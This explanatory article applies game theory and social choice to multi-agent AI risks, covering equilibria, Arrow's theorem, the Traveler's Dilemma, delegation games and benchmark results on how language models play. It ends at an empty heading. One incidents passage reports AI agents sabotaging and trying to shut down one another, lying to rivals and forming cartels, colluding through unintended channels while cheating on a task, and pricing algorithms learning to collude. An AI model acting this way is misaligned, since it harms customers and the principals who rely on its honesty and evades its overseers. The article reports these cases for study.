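# Game Theory and Computational Social Choice as Tools for Preventing Misalignment Among AI Agents

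## What are game theory and computational social choice, and what can go wrong among many AI agents?

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgements into a single decision. Computational social choice also studies the algorithms for doing this, including how to compute the outcome, how much information the procedure needs, and how hard it is to manipulate.

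Economists and political scientists developed both fields to study people, firms and states. AI researchers have adopted them because AI systems now act as agents, choosing actions to pursue an objective on behalf of a principal (the person or organisation the agent works for), and increasingly meet agents that have other principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, already listed trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to battlefield commanders among the tasks of groups of advanced agents.

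Roughly, game theory helps predict what several agents will do given their incentives, and social choice helps decide what one system should do when many people want different things from it. Both fields are used to design mechanisms, which are sets of rules, such as auctions and elections, that turn what participants report or do into an outcome. Work applying these fields to AI is uneven. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) finds stronger formal guarantees in work on learning people's preferences than in many studies of social interaction among agents.

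### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and their payoffs. A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation it might face. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, including other people's welfare. If an agent serves its principal faithfully, its payoffs are the principal's.

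The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets more by defecting, whatever Column does. Defecting gets Row 4 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. Both therefore defect, and each gets 1.

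That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. It is the only one in this game, because from any other cell at least one player does better by switching to defection. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Mutual defection is the only outcome here that is not Pareto-efficient, since both players would prefer 3, 3, even though neither has made a mistake. The two lopsided cells are efficient because any move away from 4, 0 leaves Row worse off, and any move away from 0, 4 leaves Column worse off. A game like this, in which each player's own incentive leads to a result worse for all, is a social dilemma. The prediction of mutual defection holds for a single round between players who cannot bind themselves. Repetition, enforceable contracts or penalties would make it a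 different game.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such games fall between common-interest games, where all players rank the outcomes identically, and constant-sum games such as chess, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues point out that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game secures a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a very strong AI agent for such a game without studying the agents it will meet. This guarantee does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games.

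Agents with a common interest can also have trouble coordinating. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road both want to pass safely, and "both keep left" and "both keep right" are equally good equilibria. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. Many games have several, and the definition of equilibrium does not specify which one to play.

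### Votes, cycles and Arrow's theorem

Social choice starts with each person's ranking of the options from best to worst. An aggregation rule turns these rankings into a single choice or ranking. Majority voting is the familiar rule for two options, and it works well there. With three or more, a natural extension is to hold a majority vote between every pair of options and look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others.

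Sometimes there is none. Suppose a population divides like this:

| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C |
| 40% | B, C, A |
| 30% | C, A, B |

A beats B by 60 to 40, because the 30% who put A first and the 30% who put C first both rank A above B. B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by the same margin. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though every individual's ranking is consistent. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the result. If the first vote is A against B and the winner then faces C, C wins. If the first vote is B against C, A wins, and if it is C against A, B wins.

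One response is to score the options instead. An option's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 70% of those with C, for a score of 55%, ahead of C at 50% and A at 45%. This breaks the cycle, but the order of A and B can now depend on where voters rank C. If the 40% who rank B, C, A move C to last place, A's score rises to 65% while B's stays at 55%, so A overtakes B even though nobody has changed their preference between the two.

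The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some trouble of this sort is unavoidable. In the form Arrow gave the theorem in 1963, suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Then no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies all of the following:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a complete collective ranking, free of cycles, for every possible combination of individual rankings.
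- **Pareto condition.** If every voter ranks X above Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on where voters place anything else.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever everyone else thinks.

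Pairwise majority voting violates unrestricted domain, as the cycle shows, and the Borda count violates independence. Arrow showed that no rule satisfies all of his conditions on *every* combination of rankings, which does not prove, as people sometimes think, that fair collective choice is impossible. Many real populations don't have the combinations that cause trouble. If opinions line up along a single dimension, say from more cautious to less cautious, majority cycles cannot occur. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to a rule that uses information about how strongly people feel. A designer still has to give up at least one of the theorem's requirements, and should know which one.

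AI developers make such a choice whenever they train a model on the judgements of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see pairs of outputs for the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each output a score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that an annotator prefers output x to output y is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))), where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developers then train the policy, the model that assigns each output a probability, to favour outputs with high scores. Each output's single score has to represent all the annotators, so Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treats reward modelling as preference aggregation wherever annotators inherently disagree.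 *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training loss as a "hidden ballot box", and according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the voting rule implicit in the standard loss ranks outputs as the Borda count does.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues derive three failure modes for systems of several agents, based on whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete and whether their objectives are identical, overlapping or opposed.

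Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act compatibly. Agents have the same goal if they win or lose together, as teammates do. Two agents that each want to win the same prize are rivals, because their goals are symmetric but not identical. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models. The experimenters more or less built this result in, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. But each copy followed its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

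Conflict is the failure of agents with partly different goals to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. This definition is broader than the everyday one, covering not only wars and lawsuits but also mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and fishing fleets that empty a lake without any hostility.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that were meant to compete or to check one another. The same payoff table can describe it if the players are two petrol stations, "cooperate" means keeping the price high, and "defect" means undercutting. The outcome to worry about is now 3, 3, because the customers who pay the high price are not players in the game. Pareto-efficiency takes account only of the players included in the game. Collusion also does not require intent in any rich sense. Hammond and colleagues note that a pricing algorithm may simply learn that high prices are profitable.

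The remedies differ accordingly. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It argues that shared standards and good error handling can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion follow from what the agents stand to gain and will appear under some conditions regardless of safety training. That last claim assumes that agents reliably maximise a utility function. Whether language models do so is an empirical question, and the argument is weaker to the extent that they don't.

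Both incentive-driven failures have occurred in practice. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents shared a codebase but had slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. They tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage. As an example of collusion, Anderson cites OpenAI agents that should have worked independently but coordinated through unintended channels during an attack on the company Hugging Face.

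Guarding against one failure can also lead to another. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude began lying to rivals and forming cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training, and a later model trained without either did not show it. Conversely, Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under an orchestrating agent helped make them defer to other agents in the Hugging Face case.

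### Why a well-aligned agent is not enough

In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it does what its principal wants and values. Misalignment is then a fault one can look for by examining that system. The three failures above can occur without any such fault, and even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can provably do badly together. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues exclude single-system alignment from their study, along with any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with one system. Separating the problems is also useful in practice because they need different remedies. The obvious remedy for an agent that pursues the wrong goal is retraining, but if every agent has the right goal and the group still fails, somebody has to change the rules under which the agents interact.

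Testing has to change too. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) looks at agents that draw on a common energy reserve: a withdrawal can serve one agent's current demand perfectly well, and similar withdrawals by several agents can empty the reserve for all of them. Evaluating each agent in isolation can miss this. *Worse Together* (2026) finds that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems and lower the group's results. A team leader would be one solution, but systems that grow up without a designer may not have one. There is a question of authority as well. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, observe that safeguards inside a model or around a single agent belong to whoever operates it, so other parties cannot rely on them. (They have a commercial interest in the point, having designed a system for enforcing rules between agents.)

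The categories overlap in real incidents. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face case seem to have found one another mainly after they had started looking for ways to cheat on their task, so individual misbehaviour probably came first and the group made it worse. Anderson calls such interpretations somewhat speculative, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those tests and many details remain unpublished.

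### One human or many, one AI or many

Andrew Critch and David Krueger made an early attempt to map this area in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and classify cases first by the number of human stakeholders, then by the number of AI systems. An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as a single person. The examples in this table illustrate the four cases.

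| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: a person and an assistant | Single/multi: a company and its own fleet of agents |
| **Many human stakeholders** | Multi/single: a chatbot trained on many annotators' judgements | Multi/multi: pricing agents of rival firms |

Most technical safety research at the time concerned the top left cell, where one party delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger argued that this situation would not last long. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and competitors have reason to build their own systems. Later developments have supported this argument, which Critch and Krueger called the multiplicity thesis.

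It is less clear whether this calls for new technical work. Critch and Krueger described two views. On the optimistic view, people will coordinate by ordinary means, as governments did in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. On the pessimistic view, events may move too fast for institutions to respond, as in the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing parties' trading algorithms interacted. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which view was right, and recommended preparing for the multi/multi case in technical detail before anyone needs the results.

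*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scores ten research fields on how much contributions to them would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch's central claim is that progress on aligning one AI with one person is inadequate for that purpose and may even hurt, because better alignment makes AI products easier to release. They then arrive sooner, and society has less time to agree on treaties and rules for their use.

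This explains the score of 1 out of 10 for preference learning, the field that RLHF comes from. It also partly explains the 2 out of 10 for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the training of several agents that interact. Critch expected companies to use that research mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines with little human involvement. He saw the most promise in methods that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since these might prevent destructive clashes. But machines that cooperate very well with each other might exclude humans. He rated the field much higher, at 6, for helping researchers understand how hard it is to control groups of agents.

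Critch gave computational social choice a score of 7. He expected companies to sell alignable AI rather than hoard it, so that powerful systems would spread widely. Society would then become too fast and complicated for people to monitor unaided, and algorithms would have to help hold other algorithms to account. Somebody would have to specify what those governing algorithms should aim at when people disagree, and Critch judged social choice the most mature part of computer science for doing this, though far from ready. He thought leaving the question to future AI systems was a terrible idea, because people would lose the ability to check the answers. He also argued that regulators can more easily demand something of companies once researchers have shown that it is feasible.

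These numbers are Critch's own opinion in November 2020. He called them "entirely subjective" and said they showed essentially no deference to other researchers' judgement. Interpretability and accountability both scored 8, higher than social choice.

Several readers disagreed with Critch in the comments on his post. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought solving the single/single problem would leave people with reasonable default options, since firms and governments could use aligned AI, and agents representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that institutions need improving but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it, and he was surprised by the large gap between social choice and multi-agent learning. He also restated the direct case for alignment work, which is that it makes very capable systems less likely to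 do things nobody wants. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency does not make a society healthier, and that AI systems also need to fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair.

Others objected to different steps in the argument. The commenter Nisan suggested that some social choice solutions might first require good single/single alignment, because an agent cannot help two people draw up a contract under a third person's constraints unless it can reliably do what a person wants. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, pointed out that regulators already require such firms to document their development process and submit to audits, and that governments could ask the same of AI companies without any new algorithms. Rohin Shah traced much of the dispute to the relative size of the risks. He was considerably more optimistic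 than Critch that ordinary governance would cope, and the exchange does not settle which of them is right.

The gap between 7 and 2 also doesn't mean that Critch favored social choice over game theory, because he counted mechanism design and algorithmic game theory as parts of computational social choice and put other game-theoretic work under "agent foundations", which he scored 3. The commenter Sammy Martin pointed out that a project that trains agents and then looks for the voting rule under which they cooperate belongs to both fields, so it is unclear which of the two scores it should get.

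## Can agents that are each well aligned still produce a bad outcome together?

They can, and *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a small example. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so society, which is not a player in the game, wants the lower of the two levels to be as high as possible. Each agent wants nearly the same thing. Its payoff is the lower level plus a bonus of 4 if its own level is lower, 2 if the levels are equal, and 0 if its own level is higher.

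If both agents choose 7, society gets the best possible service and each agent gets 7 + 2 = 9. But either agent could drop to 6 and collect the full bonus, for a total of 10, while the other's payoff falls to 6. The other agent could match at 6 and get 8, but it does better by going to 5, which pays 5 + 4 = 9. The same sums apply all the way down:

| Other agent's level | Payoff from matching it | Payoff from going one lower |
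|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | not possible |

Each agent's best reply is to set its quality one level below the other's, until both reach 0. At (0, 0), the only Nash equilibrium, each agent gets 2 and would get 0 if it alone raised its quality. Society gets the worst service on the scale, and both agents would have preferred the 9 they started with.

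Conitzer and Oesterheld add that 0 is the only rationalisable strategy, meaning the only one a rational agent could choose if it believes that the other agent is rational, that the other believes the same of it, and so on. Level 7 is never a best reply. Level 6 is a best reply only to 7, so an agent that has ruled out 7 for its opponent has no reason to play 6. The same argument rules out each lower level in turn until only 0 remains.

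Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. In Kaushik Basu's original 1994 version, an airline breaks identical antiques belonging to two travellers and asks each to claim a value between 2 and 100. The airline pays both travellers the lower claim, but if the claims differ, it adds 2 for the one who claimed less and deducts 2 from the one who claimed more. The quality game has the same payoffs as Basu's game with claims from 2 to 9.

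### How small the misalignment can be

A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, so calling these particular agents almost perfectly aligned is an exaggeration. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in a footnote that adding more quality levels brings the alignment as close to perfect as one likes. The bonus is 4% of a scale from 0 to 100, and 0.4% of a scale from 0 to 1,000. Undercutting still gains an agent 1 at every step, so the equilibrium is still (0, 0), and with the 1,000-point scale society loses 1,000 units of quality instead of 7.

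This works because the incentive to undercut depends on the size of the bonus relative to a single step, regardless of the scale's length. An agent that drops one level from a tie loses 1 in quality and gains the other half of the bonus, which is 2. With a bonus below 2, undercutting would leave the agent worse off, and (7, 7) would be an equilibrium. It would also be an equilibrium if the only levels were 0 and 7, since an agent that dropped to 0 would get 4 instead of 9. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models that uses the game with 8 to 64 claim levels, sets the bonus by a formula that always keeps undercutting profitable. So a tiny misalignment can ruin the outcome, but only if agents can lower their quality in even smaller steps. Many real choices, such as how much computing time to spend on a task, are that fine-grained.

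Conitzer and Oesterheld offer a second reading, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with its own group of people but the two groups' interests conflict slightly. Retraining either agent to serve its group better would then change nothing. This reading avoids the objection that the agents are still misaligned because society doesn't care who gets the bonus.

### What the argument assumes

The prediction of (0, 0) depends on each agent maximising only its own payoff. If each agent adds a fraction of the other's payoff to its own, the result can change. Undercutting from (7, 7) raises one agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, so agents have no reason to undercut once the fraction exceeds one third, which is well short of full altruism. This doesn't guarantee a good result, because every tie is then an equilibrium, including (0, 0). An agent that raises its quality alone loses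 its half of the bonus to the other agent without improving the service. Only agents that ignore the bonus and care only about the quality of the service can choose 7 without risking regret.

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prediction assumes that the agents interact only once and cannot make binding commitments. It can fail if they can read each other's code.

The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the agents reason through every step. An agent can reject 7 without thinking about its opponent's reasoning, but to get down to 0 it has to work through a seven-link chain of beliefs about beliefs. An agent that stopped after two or three steps would choose 5 or 4. With a scale of 1,000, the chain has a thousand links, so the version of the game with the smallest misalignment also requires the most reasoning.

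Agents can reach the equilibrium by learning instead of reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff to converge to it, and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, says the same of any standard reinforcement learning algorithm if both agents use it. Such an algorithm doesn't need a model of its opponent, only repeated experience in which slightly lower quality yields a slightly higher payoff. This is a theoretical claim about simple learners, and it is less clear that it holds for agents built on language models, which learn much of their behaviour from human text.

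### How people and language models play

People often don't undercut. Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, cite an experiment in which expert players tended to make claims in the mid-90s, although the theory predicts 2. They also cite evidence that people move towards the equilibrium as the penalty grows, even though the size of the penalty doesn't change the equilibrium. A University of Virginia teaching page, Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), likewise reports that play in the laboratory can be far from the prediction when the penalty is relatively low and converges to it when the penalty is high.

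In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied the two players' bonuses and penalties separately. When both changed together, the change in a player's own bonus explained the whole effect on that player's claims. People also differ in how far they follow the chain of reasoning, according to a chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) in which subjects played many variants of the game without learning the results.

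These findings count against the strongest form of the argument. In Basu's terms, the eight-level table has a penalty of 2 on a range of 7, which is proportionally large, so people might well undercut there too. Lengthening the scale makes the agents almost perfectly aligned, but it also produces a game in which people tend to cooperate. If AI agents play as people do, near-perfect alignment is much safer than the equilibrium suggests.

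Roberts and colleagues offer a little evidence that some language models do. They described the game to several copies of two small open models, Solar and Mistral, and randomly disabled parts of the network in each copy to check that the results were stable. They then measured how likely the model was to call each claim, 99 or 100, the "best" option and how likely it was to call it the "worst". With a penalty of 2, both models showed no preference between the two claims. With a penalty of 20, they preferred 99, but only on one of the two measures.

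An agent that doesn't prefer claiming 99 to claiming 100 never starts lowering its claim, so the result fits the human pattern. But it covers only one pair of claims, and the models never played anyone. Both models are very weak by today's standards, and the method didn't let them reason before judging. A current agent that works through the payoffs at length could behave quite differently. Other games provide more evidence, including fifteen comparisons of models with people collected in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026).

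### Delegation games

The quality game shows that alignment between an agent and its principal is a separate matter from how well the agents do together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, turn this into a general model. A delegation game has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. Every combination of the agents' actions has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. Sourbut and colleagues then define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

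| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control of one agent by its principal** | Individual alignment: how similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | Individual capability: how close the agent comes to its best reply to what the others do |
| **Cooperation among the agents** | Collective alignment: how similar the agents' preferences are to one another | Collective capability: how far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium towards their best joint outcome |

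Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, changes the numbers but not the player's choices, so Sourbut and colleagues shift and rescale every payoff function to a standard form before measuring the distance between them. Individual alignment is 1 minus half that distance, so it equals 1 for identical preferences and 0 for exactly opposite ones. Collective alignment uses the distance between each agent's preferences and those of a hypothetical agent that cares only about the group's total payoff, and gives more weight to agents with more at stake.

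Individual capability is the share of the available gain that an agent secures. If an agent's worst reply to the others would give it 0, its best would give it 10, and it gets 9, its capability is 0.9. For agents that are individually perfect, a collective capability of 0 means they are guaranteed only the total payoff of the worst equilibrium, and 1 means they reach the highest total payoff. In the quality game, two such agents that held quality at 3 would close three sevenths of the gap between those payoffs.

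Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the model with two self-driving cars that each choose between the Autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). Congestion makes the outcome worse if both take the same road.

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get a total of 5 when they could have had 10. The main problem is control, because the first passenger likes the beachfront and the first car doesn't. That pair's individual alignment is only 1/3, compared with 5/6 for the second pair. If each car had its passenger's preferences, the best outcome (B, A) would be an equilibrium.

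In other games, better control doesn't help. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are Prisoner's Dilemmas in which every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and plays perfectly, yet the principals lose almost everything they could lose. On a scale from 0 to 1, mutual cooperation might be worth 0.995 to each principal and mutual defection 0.005, and mutual defection would still be the only equilibrium. The same researchers prove a stronger result with the Traveler's Dilemma, where collective alignment also approaches 1 as the number of levels grows, while the principals' loss approaches the whole range of their payoffs. So even perfect control combined with nearly perfect agreement among the agents doesn't limit the loss.

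Their main theorem gives an upper limit that does hold. In simplified notation:

principals' loss ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + R

The principals' loss is the gap between the highest average payoff they could have had and the one they get. M depends on how far each agent's preferences depart from its principal's, and is zero when individual alignment is perfect. The terms in the bracket describe the agents' own average payoffs and capability. The best average payoff they could reach is w*, their worst equilibrium gives w₀, and wₑ is the worst they can do when each falls somewhat short of its best response. CC is their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. R accounts for differences between the relative weights the agents give the parties and those in the principals' own payoffs.

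Suppose the agents in the quality game have exactly their principals' payoffs and always find their best replies. Then M and R are zero, r is 1, w₀ and wₑ are both 2, and w* is 9. The limit becomes 7 × (1 − CC), so it depends only on how well the agents can cooperate.

Small errors can do far more harm with several agents than with one. In some games, the only exact equilibrium is ideal for everybody, but agents that each fall slightly short of their best reply can end up with almost nothing. Even perfect alignment with the principals, combined with perfect individual and collective capability, guarantees only a Pareto-efficient outcome. The agents might cooperate flawlessly on a deal that strongly favours one principal, and so miss the outcome with the highest total welfare.

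The proofs show that terrible cases exist, but not how common they are. Sourbut and colleagues generated random games to study more typical cases, mostly holding three of the measures fixed and varying the fourth. The principals did better as each measure rose. In small games with the other measures at 0.9, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy with only about ten possible outcomes. This result is somewhat encouraging for people who work on aligning single agents, but real interactions are not random games, and people often build markets and contests in which interests clash.

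The measures would be difficult to apply to deployed systems because one has to know or estimate what every agent and principal would get from outcomes that may never occur. In the simulations, estimates of alignment were much more accurate than estimates of capability. To separate individual from collective capability, Sourbut and colleagues had to assume that an observer could watch the agents act both alone and together.

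### Agents with the same goal and different conventions

Agents can fail even when their collective alignment is perfect. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, both drivers are supposed to let an emergency vehicle through, so neither gains by undercutting the other. Yet when one driver was trained on American rules and the other on Indian rules, the pair blocked the vehicle in most runs. A pair of unspecialised base models rarely did.

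GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about each country's driving rules, people reviewed them, and the experimenters used them to fine-tune two copies of GPT-3.5, which acted as the drivers. In each simulation, an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene in text, and each driver replied with an action, such as moving to the right lane or maintaining speed. A run counted as a failure if the two actions conflicted and blocked the emergency vehicle. The drivers had no earlier encounters to learn from.

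Forty runs are enough to show that the difference is not due to chance. If the runs were independent, the plausible range for the true failure rate is roughly 62% to 88% for the mixed pair and 1% to 17% for the base models. But the base models are a weak control. They were copies of each other, so they probably shared any default they had. Fine-tuning on a small set of questions might also have made the models worse drivers in general, and this design can't separate that effect from the clash of conventions. Two copies both trained on American rules would have been a better control.

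The experiment is also weak evidence of how often such failures would happen on real roads. Hammond and colleagues caution that it leaves out complex sensors and continuous control, and a vehicle sold in a country would normally follow that country's rules. More capable models could still fail in the same way if they held incompatible conventions and had no way to discover this. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found some related evidence in abstract games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, they report that GPT-4-generation models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and worse in those that require coordination.

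Communication would solve the driving problem in most cases. Hammond and colleagues note that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. If the agents have no time to communicate or no shared channel, they need a common convention in advance. In the one-shot quality game, an announcement would not help even with unlimited time, because an agent that promised to choose 7 would still gain by choosing 6, and the other agent would know it.

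## Do language model agents behave as game theory predicts?

The predicted collapse to the lowest quality level in the Traveler's Dilemma depends on agents playing an equilibrium. Such predictions are useful for safety work only if real agents play something near an equilibrium or depart from it in a regular way. If an agent always gave its opponent's payoff half the weight of its own, a designer could add that weight to the payoffs and solve the new game. Many language models are much harder to plan for because they cooperate under one description of a game and defect under another description of the same game.

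### High-stakes scenarios as games

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4o and Llama 3 to late-2025 systems such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on stories based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of some 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks in which several parties make strategic choices and matched each to one or more of six standard two-player games. It then wrote a story for each match and graded the stories for realism and for fit with the game. About 85% passed, leaving 1,535 in the benchmark. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. As a check, two team members sorted 30 stories into the six games from the text alone, and they agreed on 26.

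Each model read every story twice, once from each side, and chose between two actions without learning the other side's choice. The scores therefore measure how a model plays a single round against a copy of itself. A pair of choices counts as a success if it gives the highest possible total payoff.

| Game | What the players face | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting always pays more, but mutual defection is worse for both than mutual cooperation | 490 | 47% |
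| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | A joint project pays best, but attempting it alone pays worst | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both want to match and don't mind on which option | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | The same option is best for both | 28 | 100% |

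Overall, the models succeeded in 61% of scenarios. Players tossing coins would succeed 25% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and about half the time in the two games where players only need to choose the same option, so the models did slightly worse than chance in the Battle of the Sexes. Two copies of one model often each insist on their favourite option, and pairing different models raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

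The high score for Coordination is also partly because models tend to pick whichever option comes first in the text. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, success fell by about 10 points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models reached the predicted outcome, mutual defection, in only 32% of scenarios. Failure to recognize the equilibrium can't fully explain this, at least for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the equilibrium 87% of the time in a separate test, but two copies of it both defected in only 9% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios.

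### The same game in different words

Cobben and colleagues also gave 14 of the models the same games as bare tables of payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 29% to 91%. Some of the individual changes are startling:

| Model | Both cooperate: story | Both cooperate: bare payoffs | Both defect: story | Both defect: bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
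| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 5% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% | 65% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Not every such switch reflects strategic reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, also switched to 100% mutual defection, but with bare payoffs it failed every No Conflict game, in which one option is clearly best for both players. It probably just chose the same label each time.

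A milder change kept the story and added the numerical payoffs. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, this raised equilibrium play by about 8 points and reduced the frequency of the best joint outcome by about 11 points. That frequency fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

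Models that seem rational with numbers and irrational with stories may not be irrational at all, because the stories contain information that the tables leave out. In one story, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial each decide whether to explain every risk to patients or hurry them into signing. The payoffs reflect the psychiatrists' careers and funding. The patients, who would suffer most from a bad choice, aren't players. Since payoffs are meant to cover everything a player cares about, a model that gives weight to the patients' welfare is playing a different game from the one in the table, and Claude Opus 4.5 may well be playing an equilibrium in both the numerical version and the story.

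If the theory is defended this way, nobody can use it to predict play without first knowing how much weight a model gives to outsiders, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Cobben and colleagues offer a clue from the written reasoning of four models. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points more common in games that ended badly, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common in games that ended well. But a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its choice.

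Cooperation also raises a question of loyalty, because the models were in effect advising one side and the stories state which outcome that side likes best. An adviser that cooperates anyway is good for society and for a client whose rival has the same adviser, but it can hurt a client whose rival has a different one. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 44 points lower than with its own copy, and the most cooperative models generally lost the most.

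### Telling models about contracts and mediators

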